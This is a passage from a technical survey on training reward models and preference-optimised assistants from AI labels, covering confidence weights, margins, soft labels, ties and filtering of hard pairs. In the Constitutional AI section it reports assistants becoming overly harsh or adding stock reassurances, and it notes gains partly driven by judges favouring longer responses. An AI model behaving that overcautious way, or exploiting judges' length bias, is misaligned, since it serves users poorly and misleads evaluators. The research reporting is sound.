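The second version never gives a tie less than half the weight of a certain pair, and it did worse than the first. The third removes exact ties but weights a modest preference like a strong one, and it did worst. Raw score gaps need a limit if they are used as weights. *CAMEL* measures confidence as the absolute difference between the log-probabilities of the two verdicts, which has no maximum. If that difference were the weight, a pair with a difference of 10 would count twice as much as one with a difference of 5, although the labeler is more than 99 percent sure of both.

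### How well the result holds up

Each figure comes from a single training run. Afzali and colleagues estimated the spread by splitting the test set into three parts, and the standard deviation across the parts was mostly between 1 and 5 points. This estimate doesn't include variation between training runs. The 0.6-point lead with 20 percent of the labels therefore shows only that the two methods performed about equally. Equal performance would still greatly reduce the number of human labels needed.

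The unweighted method in the main table also trained its labeler differently from CW-PO. Labelers trained that way agreed with human labels on about 55 percent of pairs, compared with 65 percent for the CW-PO labelers, so some of the gain may come from better labels rather than from weighting.

More seriously, the experiments can't show that weighting beats filtering, because they evidently differed in more than the method. Across six combinations of assistant and dataset, weighting averaged 72.3 percent and filtering to the top 30 percent averaged 68.5, but more than half of that difference comes from one combination, Qwen2.5 7B on helpfulness. The baselines trained on human labels don't match between the experiments. On the combined HH-RLHF data, OPT 1.3B scores 64.4 percent in the filtering experiment and 71.5 percent in the weighting experiment, and Qwen2.5 7B scores 61.8 and 71.1. Relative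 to these baselines, filtering gained 3.3 points for OPT and 9.5 for Qwen, while weighting lost 1.6 for OPT and gained 4.1 for Qwen.

Most of the scores came from another reward model, which may favor the same kinds of responses as the small labeler, but the results were similar with GPT-4 as the judge. Across the six settings in the main table, GPT-4 chose the trained assistant over its starting version 70.6 percent of the time with weighted labels, 66.3 percent with human labels and 66.0 percent with unweighted AI labels.

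The labeler also differs from one that applies a written principle, because it is in effect a small reward model that learned from human labels on the same dataset. Its confidence becomes less useful when the responses change. Afzali and colleagues had it label new responses from Qwen2.5 3B during training. On HH-RLHF, the assistant scored 55.1 percent with weights and 56.3 percent without, compared with 85.3 percent when a dedicated reward model did the labeling. Even on familiar data, high confidence could be misplaced. In one example, a user wanted to get away with not paying taxes, and both replies were unhelpful ones about a download. The labeler gave its choice a weight of 0.9999, but the human annotator had chosen the other reply.

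The CW-PO results, like the other DPO results, are only indirect evidence about reward models, because a reward model has to score new responses while reinforcement learning trains the assistant to get high scores.

### Weighting by strength of preference

The more direct evidence on reward models comes from weighting pairs by how much better the winner is. This differs from weighting by confidence, since a labeler can be certain that one response is only slightly better. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had three to five people grade most pairs as slightly better, better or much better, and multiplied the loss by 1, 2 or 3 respectively. They describe this as showing the model the pairs with stronger preferences more often.

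On RewardBench, a Llama 3.1 70B reward model scored 91.5 with the ordinary loss and 92.7 with the weighted one. When training started from a model that had already learned to predict helpfulness ratings, the scores were 92.7 and 93.7. A gain of about one point on roughly 3,000 test pairs is suggestive but small. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues had already removed pairs on which people disagreed widely or whose average grade rounded to zero, so the experiment doesn't show how weighting handles near ties. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) later adopted the same weighted loss.

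An AI labeler can also supply the grades. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a scheme in which GPT-4o grades each pair 1, 3 or 10. More uneven weights reduce the effective sample size. If the three grades are equally common, weights of 1, 2 and 3 leave an effective sample size of 86 percent of the original, while weights of 1, 3 and 10 leave 59 percent. A developer can also learn the weights instead of setting them by hand. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) does this for reward models, partly because so much preference data comes from AI labelers, and reports that it works on human preference data.

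### Asking for a wider gap

A loss margin uses strength in another way, by asking for a wider reward gap where the preference is stronger. The margin m belongs inside the sigmoid:

loss = −log σ(d − m)

The model must now reach a gap of m before its predicted probability reaches 50 percent. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists the values Meta tried for Llama 2 in 2023: 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". The table shows how strongly different losses push the gap wider.

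| Loss | At a gap of 0 | At a gap of 1 | At a gap of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hard label (margin of 0) | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Weight of 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Margin of 1 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Margin of 3 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

A margin makes training keep widening the score gap on strong pairs after the ordinary loss would have eased off. It doesn't weaken the training signal from ties, because the loss with a margin of 0 is the ordinary loss. A margin also sets no upper limit on the gap.

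In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues print the margin m outside the logarithm, as −(log σ(d) − m). There it only adds a constant to the loss and leaves the slope unchanged, so it wouldn't affect training. Their margin runs did differ from ordinary training, so their code presumably has m inside the logarithm. They took m from the average reward gap of their ten models and concluded that margins almost always help. On the strongest tenth of the pairs, a margin alone improved the reward model only slightly, because those gaps were already wide. During reinforcement learning with the margin-only reward model, the assistant also drifted from its starting point quickly and erratically, much as it did with the ordinary one.

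Qin, Feng and Yang (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, had GPT-4 grade the strength of human preferences in HH-RLHF. Using these grades as margins raised a reward model's accuracy from 60.8 to 61.7 percent. They also tried using the average reward gap of the current training batch as the margin, which needs no grades, and applied it only to pairs with gaps below that average. Accuracy on HH-RLHF rose from 58.9 to 65.2 percent for a 410-million-parameter model, but only from 71.7 to 72.0 percent for Llama 7B. This second method is close to the opposite of confidence weighting, because it trains the model harder on the pairs below the average, which include the ties and many of the wrong labels.

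Afsharrad and colleagues object that margins and strength weights are chosen by hand, with no account of how people arrive at their grades. They instead learn thresholds that divide the range of reward gaps into intervals, one for each grade, and report results as good as or better than those of the older losses. One interval, around zero, covers pairs of about equal quality, which gives the reward gap for a tie a finite target.

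### Margins from comparisons between preferences

Preference strength is hard to grade consistently, and one labeler's "better" may be another's "slightly better". Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, instead use judgments of which of two preferences is stronger. If the preference for A over B is stronger than that for C over D, the current reward gap between C and D becomes the margin for A and B. Training treats this margin as a fixed number because the model could otherwise lower its loss by scoring D above C. They also cap the margin and compute it with a slowly updated copy of the model to keep training stable.

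They applied the method to DPO and called the result DPO-PoP. Their main experiment used UltraFeedback, with two comparisons for every preference pair, and they used the dataset's AI-generated scores to decide which preference in each comparison was stronger. They chose the comparisons either by random sampling, which picks any two preferences, or by balanced sampling ("iterative" in the paper), which makes every preference the stronger one equally often. The table gives results for Llama 3.2 3B, averaged over six training runs. The win rate is the share of prompts on which a larger reward model scored the assistant's response higher than the response of an assistant trained with ordinary DPO.

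| Method | Accuracy on UltraFeedback | RewardBench | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 71.2% | 75.5 | – |
| Weight from score difference | 72.1% | 77.1 | 53.7% |
| Margin from score difference | 71.9% | 77.5 | 61.3% |
| DPO-PoP, balanced | 80.0% | 76.7 | 57.8% |
| DPO-PoP, random | 71.1% | 78.9 | 62.4% |

The score-based weight and margin had almost the same accuracy, but the margin produced much better responses. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, however, a margin did worse than the weighted loss both times, scoring 91.5 and 93.0 on RewardBench. The studies differ in their labels, training method and measure of success, so we can't tell from them which approach is better for a reward model trained on AI labels.

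Random sampling also partly weights pairs by preference strength. Training uses only the stronger preference in each comparison, so the strongest pairs appear about four times, a middling pair about twice and the weakest almost never. Balanced sampling gives weak pairs an equal share, which raised accuracy by getting more of them right at the expense of strong ones. Chittepu and colleagues suspect that balanced sampling overfits noisy weak preferences, which would explain why it led to worse responses despite the higher accuracy.

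The results with an AI labeler were similar but on a smaller scale. GPT-4.1-mini compared the strength of preferences from a sample of 5,000 pairs, while the winner of each pair still came from UltraFeedback's scores. Chittepu and colleagues discarded the comparisons that the model labeled as ties. DPO-PoP with random sampling reached a win rate of 62.2 percent, compared with 56.9 percent for score-based margins and 50.7 percent for score-based weights. The score-based weights had the highest accuracy, at 64.0 percent, compared with 63.0 percent for DPO-PoP. All the methods scored within a point of each other on RewardBench.

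## Training on soft labels instead of forced choices

Weights and margins change how much a pair affects the reward model, but they keep the hard label, which marks one response as the winner. A soft label uses the labeler's preference probability p instead, which gives the reward gap a finite target.

### The reward gap that fits a soft label

With p as the target, the slope of the cross-entropy loss is σ(d) − p, where d is the reward gap, so training settles where σ(d) = p. Solving for the gap gives

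d = log(p / (1 − p))

For the four invented pairs, the best reward gap is 3.18 for the clear pair, 0.75 for the leaning pair, and 0.04 for both the near tie and the order-driven pair.

A near-even pair therefore teaches the reward model that two responses are about equally good. Suppose the model has learned to favor longer responses, and scores "The capital of Australia is Canberra." 2 points above the shorter "Canberra is Australia's capital." The soft label of 0.51 gives a slope of 0.37, which pulls the scores back together. Dropping the pair would leave the 2-point gap in place, and giving its hard label a weight of 0.02 would widen the gap very slightly.

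The soft-label loss also stays above zero even with a perfect fit, at 0.69 for the near tie, 0.63 for the leaning pair and 0.17 for the clear pair. A higher training loss than with hard labels therefore does not mean the reward model is worse.

### Soft, sampled, majority and weighted labels

A developer who stores only the labeler's final answer gets a hard label. At temperature 1, if the labeler answers without reasoning, that label is a random draw from p. Averaged over both outcomes, the loss is

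p · [−log σ(d)] + (1 − p) · [−log(1 − σ(d))]

which is exactly the soft-label loss. The average slope is the same too, but a single draw gives either σ(d) − 1 or σ(d), so the slope has a variance of p(1 − p). At temperature 0, a p of 0.55 nearly always becomes a label of 1, and taking the majority of many verdicts has the same effect. The table compares the options for a pair with a p of 0.55.

| Treatment | Target | Average slope at a gap of 0 | Standard deviation of the slope | Best reward gap |
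|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft label | 0.55 | −0.05 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Label sampled from p | 1 or 0 | −0.05 | 0.50 | 0.20, averaged over many draws |
| Majority label | 1 | −0.50 | 0 | None |
| Majority label, weight of 0.10 | 1 | −0.05 | 0 | None |

Soft labels and confidence weights have the same effect at a gap of 0. The soft label's slope there is 0.5 − p, and a hard label with a weight of 2p − 1 has a slope of (2p − 1)(0.5 − 1), which is also 0.5 − p. They diverge as the gap grows because weighting counts an uncertain verdict as weak evidence for a winner, while a soft label counts it as full evidence of a small difference. For the leaning pair, both start by widening the gap with a force of 0.18. At a gap of 3, the soft label narrows the gap with a force of 0.27, while the weighted label still widens it with a force of 0.02.

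In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) proved that sampled and soft labels have the same expected loss for any number of categories. They compared both with majority labels on 10,000 small images that many people had classified. The error in predicting the spread of human answers was 0.728 with majority labels, 0.510 with soft labels and 0.505 with labels resampled on each pass through the data.

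In a separate test, the error rose from 0.503 with fresh sampling to 0.546 when each sampled label stayed fixed for five passes, and to 0.669 when it stayed fixed for 50. A developer who samples one label per pair and trains for many passes also risks higher error, because the model can memorize the sampled labels. Training for a single pass limits memorization but leaves the sampling noise. Soft labels remove that noise without extra work if the probabilities are available.

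With only five votes per image, however, sampled labels did slightly better than soft ones (an error of 0.560 versus 0.586). The advantage was larger for images whose five votes were unrepresentative of the full set of answers. A vote share from five AI verdicts is a similarly rough target, so averaging the votes into a soft label may not be the best way to use them.

In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) studied graded labels for reward models, such as 0, 0.5 and 1, or five evenly spaced grades. They assumed only that the average label for a pair equals the share of the population that prefers the first response. Every scale that meets this condition gives the same expected loss, but finer scales add less noise. If 80 percent of people prefer the first response, the variance of a label can be 0.16 with two grades, 0.06 with three and 0.01 with five.

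In experiments by Liu, Pan and colleagues, finer grades produced more accurate reward models, on data like the training set and on other data. Replacing some untied pairs with ties, while keeping the total number of pairs constant, also helped. One of their scales used exact probabilities, which real annotators can't supply, so these results presumably depend on simulated labels. The researchers also suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75 percent of people would prefer the response. A developer could give an AI labeler the same instruction.

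### The labels in Constitutional AI

The best-known comparison of soft and hard AI labels comes from Bai and colleagues (2022), who wanted to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harmlessness. They first fine-tuned a model on revised versions of harmful answers, then had it write two responses to each of 182,831 prompts. People wrote 42,496 of the prompts, and a language model generated the other 140,335.

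The labeler was a language model without assistant training. Each prompt contained a few worked examples followed by a multiple-choice question that used one of the 16 principles. The reward model trained on the resulting soft labels and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness.

Drawing a principle at random is a form of label sampling. Because the loss is linear in the target, the average loss over the draws equals the loss computed with the average of p over all 16 principles. Bai and colleagues found that using many principles made the reward model more robust than using the same one throughout.

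They checked the labeler's calibration on questions about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness where they already knew the better response, and judged its probabilities reasonably well calibrated. Soft labels gave much better results than hard labels, and they suspected good calibration was the reason.

In a second version, the labeler was an assistant trained to be helpful that reasoned step by step before choosing, which pushed the probabilities close to 0 or 100 percent. Assistants trained on these labels gave more extreme responses. Clamping the probabilities to between 20 and 80 percent improved the results slightly, and a range of 40 to 60 percent improved them further, so Bai and colleagues used the narrower range for their main results.

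They describe all of these comparisons in words, without a table or a stated measure. The comparisons appear among several strategies that seemed "qualitatively" to give better and more diverse responses. The size of the improvement is therefore unknown, and it is unclear whether soft labels made the reward model more accurate or only made the trained assistant behave better.

### What clamping does to the reward

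Clamping the labels limits the target reward gap. The largest target gap is log(0.80 / 0.20), or 1.39, when labels are capped at 80 percent, and log(0.60 / 0.40), or 0.41, when they are capped at 60 percent. The 60 percent cap lowers the target gaps for the clear pair and the leaning pair from 3.18 and 0.75 to 0.41. The near tie keeps its target of 0.04.

If written reasoning has pushed nearly every probability to 0.99 or 0.01, clamping gives nearly every pair a target of 0.60 or 0.40. These labels are softer, but a near tie that the reasoning pushed to an extreme gets the same target as an obvious case. Averaging the probabilities from several runs would preserve some of the differences between pairs. Bai and colleagues averaged five runs when they measured the labeler's accuracy and saw a small improvement, but averaging multiplies the compute needed for labeling.

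Clamping may have helped mainly by making the rewards smaller. Reinforcement learning usually balances reward against a penalty for drifting from the starting model, so smaller reward gaps keep the assistant closer to that model. The clamp also applied only to the AI labels. If the human helpfulness labels were hard, as is usual, the helpfulness gaps had no such limit, and clamping would have reduced the influence of harmlessness on the combined score. That would matter for an assistant prone to overdoing harmlessness. When Bai and colleagues trained for too long, their assistants became overly harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

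### Soft labels in direct policy training

Researchers have measured soft labels more carefully in DPO. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) compares three losses on AI labels from PaLM 2-L, the large version of PaLM 2. The soft labels are its probabilities averaged over both response orders, and the hard labels are the same probabilities rounded to a winner. Ordinary DPO uses the hard labels. Conservative DPO (cDPO) uses the soft-label cross-entropy. The new method, geometric averaging, replaces the probability of each response with a weighted geometric average of the two responses' probabilities. This works out to multiplying the reward gap by 2p − 1 inside the sigmoid:

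loss = −log σ((2p − 1) · d)

At a gap of 0, the slope is 0.5 − p, the same as for a soft label or a confidence weight. Like a weighted hard label, the new loss never reduces the gap, but it pushes harder to widen a gap that is already large. For the leaning pair at a gap of 3, it pushes with a force of 0.09, compared with 0.02 for the weighted label. An exact tie has no effect.

The next table shows how often PaLM 2-L preferred the trained assistant's responses to its own. The planning tasks are everyday ones, such as arranging to see a movie.

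| Task | Hard labels (DPO) | Soft labels (cDPO) | Geometric averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 16.9% | 17.2% | 19.3% |
| Helpful dialogue | 86.2% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Harmless dialogue | 75.4% | 75.0% | 77.7% |
| Planning | 83.2% | 76.0% | 85.5% |
| Planning, without the most confident pairs | 84.8% | 68.6% | 86.9% |

Plain soft labels did worse than hard labels on every task except summaries, and did worst where uncertain pairs made up most of the data. PaLM 2-L both labeled the pairs and judged the results, so the table partly measures how well each assistant learned PaLM 2-L's preferences.

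The ranking changed when the researchers used the trained models to pick the better of two responses. Soft labels gave the best average accuracy on planning pairs. The model trained on hard labels reached 94.0 percent on pairs like those in its training data, but only 61.6 and 66.3 percent on pairs that included responses from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5.

A small simulation in the same paper suggests why soft labels could make a model better at judging responses but worse at writing them. The simulation had 100 possible actions, and the training data contained many examples of one low-reward action. The trained policy multiplied each action's frequency in the data by the exponential of its learned reward. Soft labels fit the preferences accurately, but the resulting rewards were too small to outweigh the frequency of the poor action, which remained the most likely choice. Hard labels exaggerated the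 rewards enough to outweigh that frequency.

A separate reward model compares responses, the task on which soft labels did best. The developer can set how strongly the reward changes the assistant during reinforcement learning. The poor win rates in the table are therefore weak evidence against training reward models on soft labels.

### Uniform smoothing and per-pair flip rates

Developers without label probabilities can soften their labels with uniform label smoothing, which replaces every target of 1 with 1 − ε, using the same ε for the whole dataset. With an ε of 0.1, the best gap is 2.20 for every pair, including exact ties. This keeps gaps from growing without limit, but at a gap of 0 it only reduces the size of the gradient from a tie from 0.50 to 0.40. Clamping saturated labels to between 40 and 60 percent is equivalent to smoothing with an ε of 0.4.

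*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) compares label smoothing with true soft labels on a language classification task, with labels from 100 people per item. After training on soft labels, the model's uncertainty correlated at 0.643 with human uncertainty. Five levels of smoothing gave correlations between 0.446 and 0.489, little or no improvement over the 0.487 for hard labels. Smoothing makes a model less confident overall without teaching it which items are uncertain.

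Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, estimate a separate ε for each pair, which they interpret as the probability that something reversed its correct label. They keep the hard label and calculate how likely it is after a possible reversal:

P(observed label) = (1 − ε) · σ(d) + ε · (1 − σ(d))

The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. Suppose ε is 0.2 and the model scores the labeled loser 3 points above the labeled winner. All three losses train the model toward the labeled ranking, but the gradient with respect to the score difference has a magnitude of 0.95 with an ordinary hard label, 0.75 with uniform smoothing, and only 0.12 with the flip-aware loss. The flip-aware gradient is small because, given the model's scores, the label was probably flipped. At an ε of 0.5 the gradient is zero, so the loss effectively drops the pair, whereas a soft label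 of 0.5 trains the model to score the two responses equally. Above 0.5, the flip-aware loss trains the model to prefer the labeled loser.

A small logistic model estimates ε from the lengths of the responses, their probabilities under the assistant, and the current reward gap. Xu and colleagues alternate between training this model and training the assistant. They tested the method with DPO, mostly on simulated reversals. The table gives accuracy on clean test pairs from UltraFeedback.

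| Assistant and share of labels reversed | DPO | Uniform smoothing | Per-pair flip rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, none added | 68.2% | 67.2% | 73.1% |
| Pythia 1B, 20% | 58.6% | 59.0% | 69.8% |
| Pythia 1B, 40% | 51.9% | 53.9% | 70.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 40% | 65.0% | 65.7% | 78.9% |

The large gains at 40 percent probably overstate the method's value for AI labels. The simulated reversals came from a logistic model based on the same kinds of features that the estimator uses, and real labeling errors may not follow such a simple pattern. Without added reversals, accuracy was still 5 points higher than with DPO, but the assistant's responses were no better. The method can also miss a consistent bias, such as favoring longer responses, if the model learns it from the labels.

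### When soft labels mislead

Soft labels train the reward model to match p, including any error in it. In the most confident group of the invented labeler from the calibration table, the average probability is 0.97, but only 82 percent of the verdicts are right. The soft labels in that group correspond to a reward gap of about 3.5, while a probability of 0.82 corresponds to only 1.5. In the group around 0.75, the soft labels correspond to a gap of 1.1, and the measured accuracy to 0.6. Dividing each log-probability difference by about 2 would correct most of this error.

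A small labeled sample may be enough to make the correction. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes a language-model judge that needed about a hundred labels to be debiased and calibrated. The researchers used its probabilities as rewards for a math model, without training a separate reward model. The math model gained 4.65 points on MATH500, a set of competition problems, as much as with rewards from the answer key. But the calibration failed on problems the math model mostly got wrong, and the judge's rewards helped less than the answer key on those problems. A correction that works on average can therefore fail on hard pairs.

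Response order can also produce a false tie. For the order-driven pair, a soft label of 0.51 trains the model at full weight to treat the two responses as equal, although the labeler never judged them equal. If most people would prefer one of them, the label pushes the model away from the correct ranking. Confidence weighting is safer here because it gives the pair almost no influence. In the earlier example of a strong position bias, averaging reduced a preference that implied a gap of 2 to a p of 0.63, which implies a gap of only about 0.5. A developer who stores the readings from both orders can restrict soft labels to pairs where the two readings roughly agree.

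A calibrated soft label can still reflect the labeler's uncertainty rather than the difference in quality between two responses. The soft label of 0.68 for the ibuprofen pair favors the right response, but it is that low because the labeler was unsure about the pharmacology, and training on it treats that doubt as a small difference in quality.

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar problem in reward models that score each step of a solution. Each step's soft label was estimated from eight attempts to complete the solution from that point. Soft and hard labels performed about equally on 3 million examples, but hard labels did substantially better after a consensus filter reduced the data to 1.5 million. The paper attributes this to soft labels below 1 on many fully correct steps and to the roughness of estimates from eight attempts.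 A step in a proof is usually right or wrong, so a label of 0.6 reflects the difficulty of finishing the problem more than the quality of the step.

Accuracy alone is a poor test of these treatments. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) randomly reversed labels in HH-RLHF before training reward models. For DeBERTa, a small model, reversing about 16 percent of the labels halved the average reward gap, but accuracy stayed above 61 percent even with 30 percent reversed. Randomly reversing labels is equivalent to sampling them from a smoothed target, which in theory shrinks the gaps but leaves the ranking much the same. A soft label could likewise improve the size of the gaps without changing accuracy.

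Soft labels can also look better than they are when the test labels come from the same source as the training labels. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) compares synthetic and human labels for images of ambiguous digits. When the synthetic labels also determined the correct answers, models trained on them scored about 28 percent higher on the ambiguous images than models trained on human labels.

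### Ties as a third outcome

Soft labels represent a tie as an even chance of winning. A reward model can instead treat a tie as a separate outcome, using an extension of Bradley–Terry that the statisticians Rao and Kupper published in 1967:

P(response 1 wins) = σ(d − log θ)

P(response 2 wins) = σ(−d − log θ)

The remaining probability goes to a tie. The parameter θ is at least 1, and larger values make ties more likely. With a θ of 5, the probability of a tie is 67 percent at a gap of 0 and 19 percent at a gap of 3. Training on a tie therefore pulls the gap toward 0. Training on a win works like a hard label with a margin of log 5, or 1.61, so it still sets no upper limit on the gap. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) builds this model into DPO, along with a 1970 alternative by Davidson.

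*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) shows that an ordinary reward model underestimates the differences between responses when annotators who see a tie have to choose at random. With the tie parameter θ set to 5, a true reward difference of 2 is estimated as 1.30. The order of the responses doesn't change. Giving ties a soft label of 0.5 has the same effect, because the expected loss is the same as with a random choice.

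They also had two language models look for ties among the more than 160,000 pairs in HH-RLHF. Llama 3 70B marked 847 pairs as ties and Qwen2 72B marked 3,553, so the number depends heavily on the labeler. They then trained assistants on mixtures of tied and untied pairs. The tie-aware version of DPO did better against ordinary DPO as the share of ties increased, and won clearly when all the pairs were ties. But ordinary DPO was a weak baseline because it had to learn from forced choices on those ties. Dropping the ties would have made a stronger baseline.

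Two studies of reward models for generated video show that the source of the ties matters. *Reward Lightning* (2026) reports that ordinary Bradley–Terry training often gave tied videos clearly different scores, while adding a tie outcome kept their scores close. In *SoliReward* (2025), however, adding 150,000 ties between pairs of bad videos made the reward model less accurate. Annotators had rated each video separately, and two videos that both fail a check for deformed bodies may not be equally bad. An AI labeler that scores responses one at a time can create the same kind of false tie, as GPT-5 did when it gave both responses the same score in most of the pairs in Landesberg's test.

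Studies that directly compare keeping ties with dropping them have had mixed results. Liu, Pan and colleagues found that keeping some ties helped. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, dropping them improved accuracy, and the best reward model matched human preferences on about 61 percent of pairs. *RENEW* (2026) covers models that learn from preferences to predict how simple game environments change. Labeling ties as 0.5 instead of dropping them made only a small difference, helping in some games and hurting in others.

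The main benefit of learning from ties is that equally good responses get similar scores, and tests that only check which response scores higher can miss this. *RewardBench 2* (2025) includes a set of questions with several valid answers. To do well on them, a reward model must score every valid answer above every wrong one, and the gap between valid and wrong answers must be wider than the spread among the valid ones. Published comparisons of soft and hard labels from a current AI labeler on a test like this are hard to find.

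## Whether filtering removes the pairs a reward model most needs

Dropping or down-weighting uncertain pairs assumes they are worth less than clear ones. The main objection is that a reward model learns little from a pair it would have ranked correctly anyway, so close pairs may be the most useful. Statistical theory supports this objection for some close pairs but not others.

### How much one comparison can teach

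Suppose the reward is linear, meaning that each response has a few measurable features, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and its reward is a weighted sum of them. Training then has to estimate the weights. If the verdicts follow the Bradley–Terry probabilities, one comparison provides this much information about a feature's weight:

information = p(1 − p) × (difference between the responses in that feature)²

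This is the Fisher information, a standard measure of how precisely data determine an unknown number. The first factor falls from 0.25 at an even split to 0.09 when p is 0.9 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99, because a verdict that was nearly certain in advance hardly changes the estimate. The second factor is included because comparing two equally helpful responses provides no information about how much helpfulness counts.

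In the invented pairs below, both features have a true weight of 1. The last column adds up the information about the two weights.

| Pair | Difference in helpfulness | Difference in harmlessness | p | Confidence | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear win | +2 | +1 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.23 |
| Trade-off | +2 | −2 | 0.50 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Near tie | +0.1 | −0.1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.005 |

A confidence filter drops both the trade-off and the near tie, although the trade-off carries 400 times as much information as the near tie and about nine times as much as the clear win.

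Filtering loses the most information about the relative weight of helpfulness and harmlessness, because clear wins, in which both favor the same response, barely test it. Suppose a model is fitted to 1,000 clear wins, half with differences of +2 in helpfulness and +1 in harmlessness and half with the reverse. It has to extrapolate to the trade-off pair, and its predicted reward gap there has a standard error of 0.60, so it could easily favor either response by a noticeable margin. Adding 100 trade-off pairs lowers the standard error to 0.19.

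The formula assumes that the verdicts depend on the rewards, which isn't true when the labeler is guessing. If the labeler guesses on a fraction g of pairs like this one, and we can't tell which, the first factor at an even split falls from 0.25 to 0.25 × (1 − g)². At g = 0.8, it is 0.01. A hard pair with two very different responses can therefore still give the reward model almost no information, because the labeler's verdicts on such pairs are mostly guesses. The formula also treats each label as a random draw from p, but verdicts at temperature 0 aren't random draws.

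A developer could look for trade-offs by measuring how different the two responses are. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, did this for UltraFeedback with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The embeddings tended to be further apart when the two responses had similar quality scores. Pang and colleagues found this counterintuitive and suspect a weakness in the embedding model. If the pattern is real, many of the UltraFeedback pairs with similar scores are not near-duplicates. Text similarity is only a rough guide, though, because "take 5 mg" and "take 50 mg" are almost the same text and one may be dangerous.

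### Evidence that hard pairs do harm

The information formula doesn't account for whether a model can learn from a pair. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* that hard pairs can make an assistant worse even when correctly labeled, because they exceed the model's capacity.

Selective DPO first splits the preference data in half at random, trains a model with DPO on each half, and measures the loss on every pair using the model that was not trained on it. It does this three times and averages each pair's losses. It then trains the assistant on the half of the pairs with the lowest average loss, starting with the easiest. Because no model scores its own training pairs, memorization can't hide a wrong label, as it could with the ten reward models in *Secrets of RLHF Part II*.

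A reward gap of zero gives a loss of 0.69, and a loss above that means the models ranked the labeled loser higher, not that the pair is close. Selective DPO therefore first removes the pairs on which the models contradict the label, and a filter on the labeler's confidence would remove different pairs. When Gao and colleagues sorted the pairs into easy, medium and difficult groups, the gap between GPT-4's two ratings was about the same in all three. But Pang and colleagues report a clear correlation between the rating gap and the loss.

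The table shows the results on UltraFeedback. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge prefers the assistant's response over GPT-4 Turbo's on 805 prompts. Its length-controlled version corrects for the judge's preference for longer responses.

| Test | Mistral 7B, all pairs | Mistral 7B, easiest half | Llama 3 8B, all pairs | Llama 3 8B, easiest half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 12.5% | 28.9% | 15.5% | 25.3% |
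| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 15.1% | 27.1% | 18.2% | 24.9% |
| Arena-Hard | 10.4% | 17.0% | 15.9% | 24.1% |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 7.3 | 7.4 | 7.7 | 8.0 |

The gain of 9 to 16 percent on AlpacaEval 2 reported in the abstract is in percentage points. In relative terms, Mistral's win rate more than doubled. In a related experiment with four assistants, training on the easy pairs in random order worked about as well as ordering them from easiest to hardest, so the benefit came mainly from leaving out the hard pairs.

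Some of the gain comes from longer responses, a tendency Gao and colleagues acknowledge. When Pang and colleagues tested Selective DPO on Llama 3 8B with GPT-4.1 as the judge, it raised the raw win rate from 16.8 to 30.4 percent, but its length-controlled win rate was 8.9 percent, slightly below ordinary DPO's 9.4 percent. Their version may have been poorly tuned, since with a different starting model it scored only 3.3 percent, against 19.5 percent for DPO.

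### Whether the hard pairs were errors

Gao and colleagues tested whether the hard pairs were simply mislabeled by reversing the labels on the hardest 40 percent of a smaller dataset from the company Argilla, which has about 7,000 carefully chosen pairs. Mistral's performance still fell when training reached those pairs. Reversing the labels should have helped if most were wrong, so most were probably right. A large minority could still have been wrong, because if 30 percent were wrong, reversing them all would leave 70 percent wrong. UltraFeedback, where Gao and colleagues measured the main gains, also has more labeling errors than the Argilla data.

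Their examples suggest that difficulty has several causes. In the three easiest Argilla pairs, the rejected response is full of giggling and bouncing, so a model can get them right by learning to avoid a silly style. Around the 60th percentile, the labels are right but the tasks need skill, such as adding 62,944,725 to 438,869,736,559,012 or translating Japanese into Filipino. At the hardest end, some labels are wrong. In one pair, the user asked only for punctuation, but the label favors a response that also describes the coastline at length over one that only adds the punctuation.

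Comparing models of different sizes gives better evidence that many hard pairs are worth learning from. Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on the Argilla pairs, from easy to hard. On average, performance peaked after the easiest 64 percent of pairs for the 3B model, 71 percent for the 7B model and 81 percent for the 14B model. If the pairs between 64 and 81 percent had been ambiguous, a larger model would have gained nothing from them. A developer who tunes a filter on a small model may therefore discard pairs that a larger one could use. In another test, a difficulty ranking from the 3B model helped train the 7B model, but less than the 7B model's own ranking did.

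Filtering also had a drawback that the chat benchmarks did not show. The next table gives scores on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

| Assistant | GSM8K, all pairs | GSM8K, easiest half | TruthfulQA, all pairs | TruthfulQA, easiest half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 30.4 | 14.5 | 53.1 | 52.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 82.8 | 80.4 | 60.9 | 63.8 |
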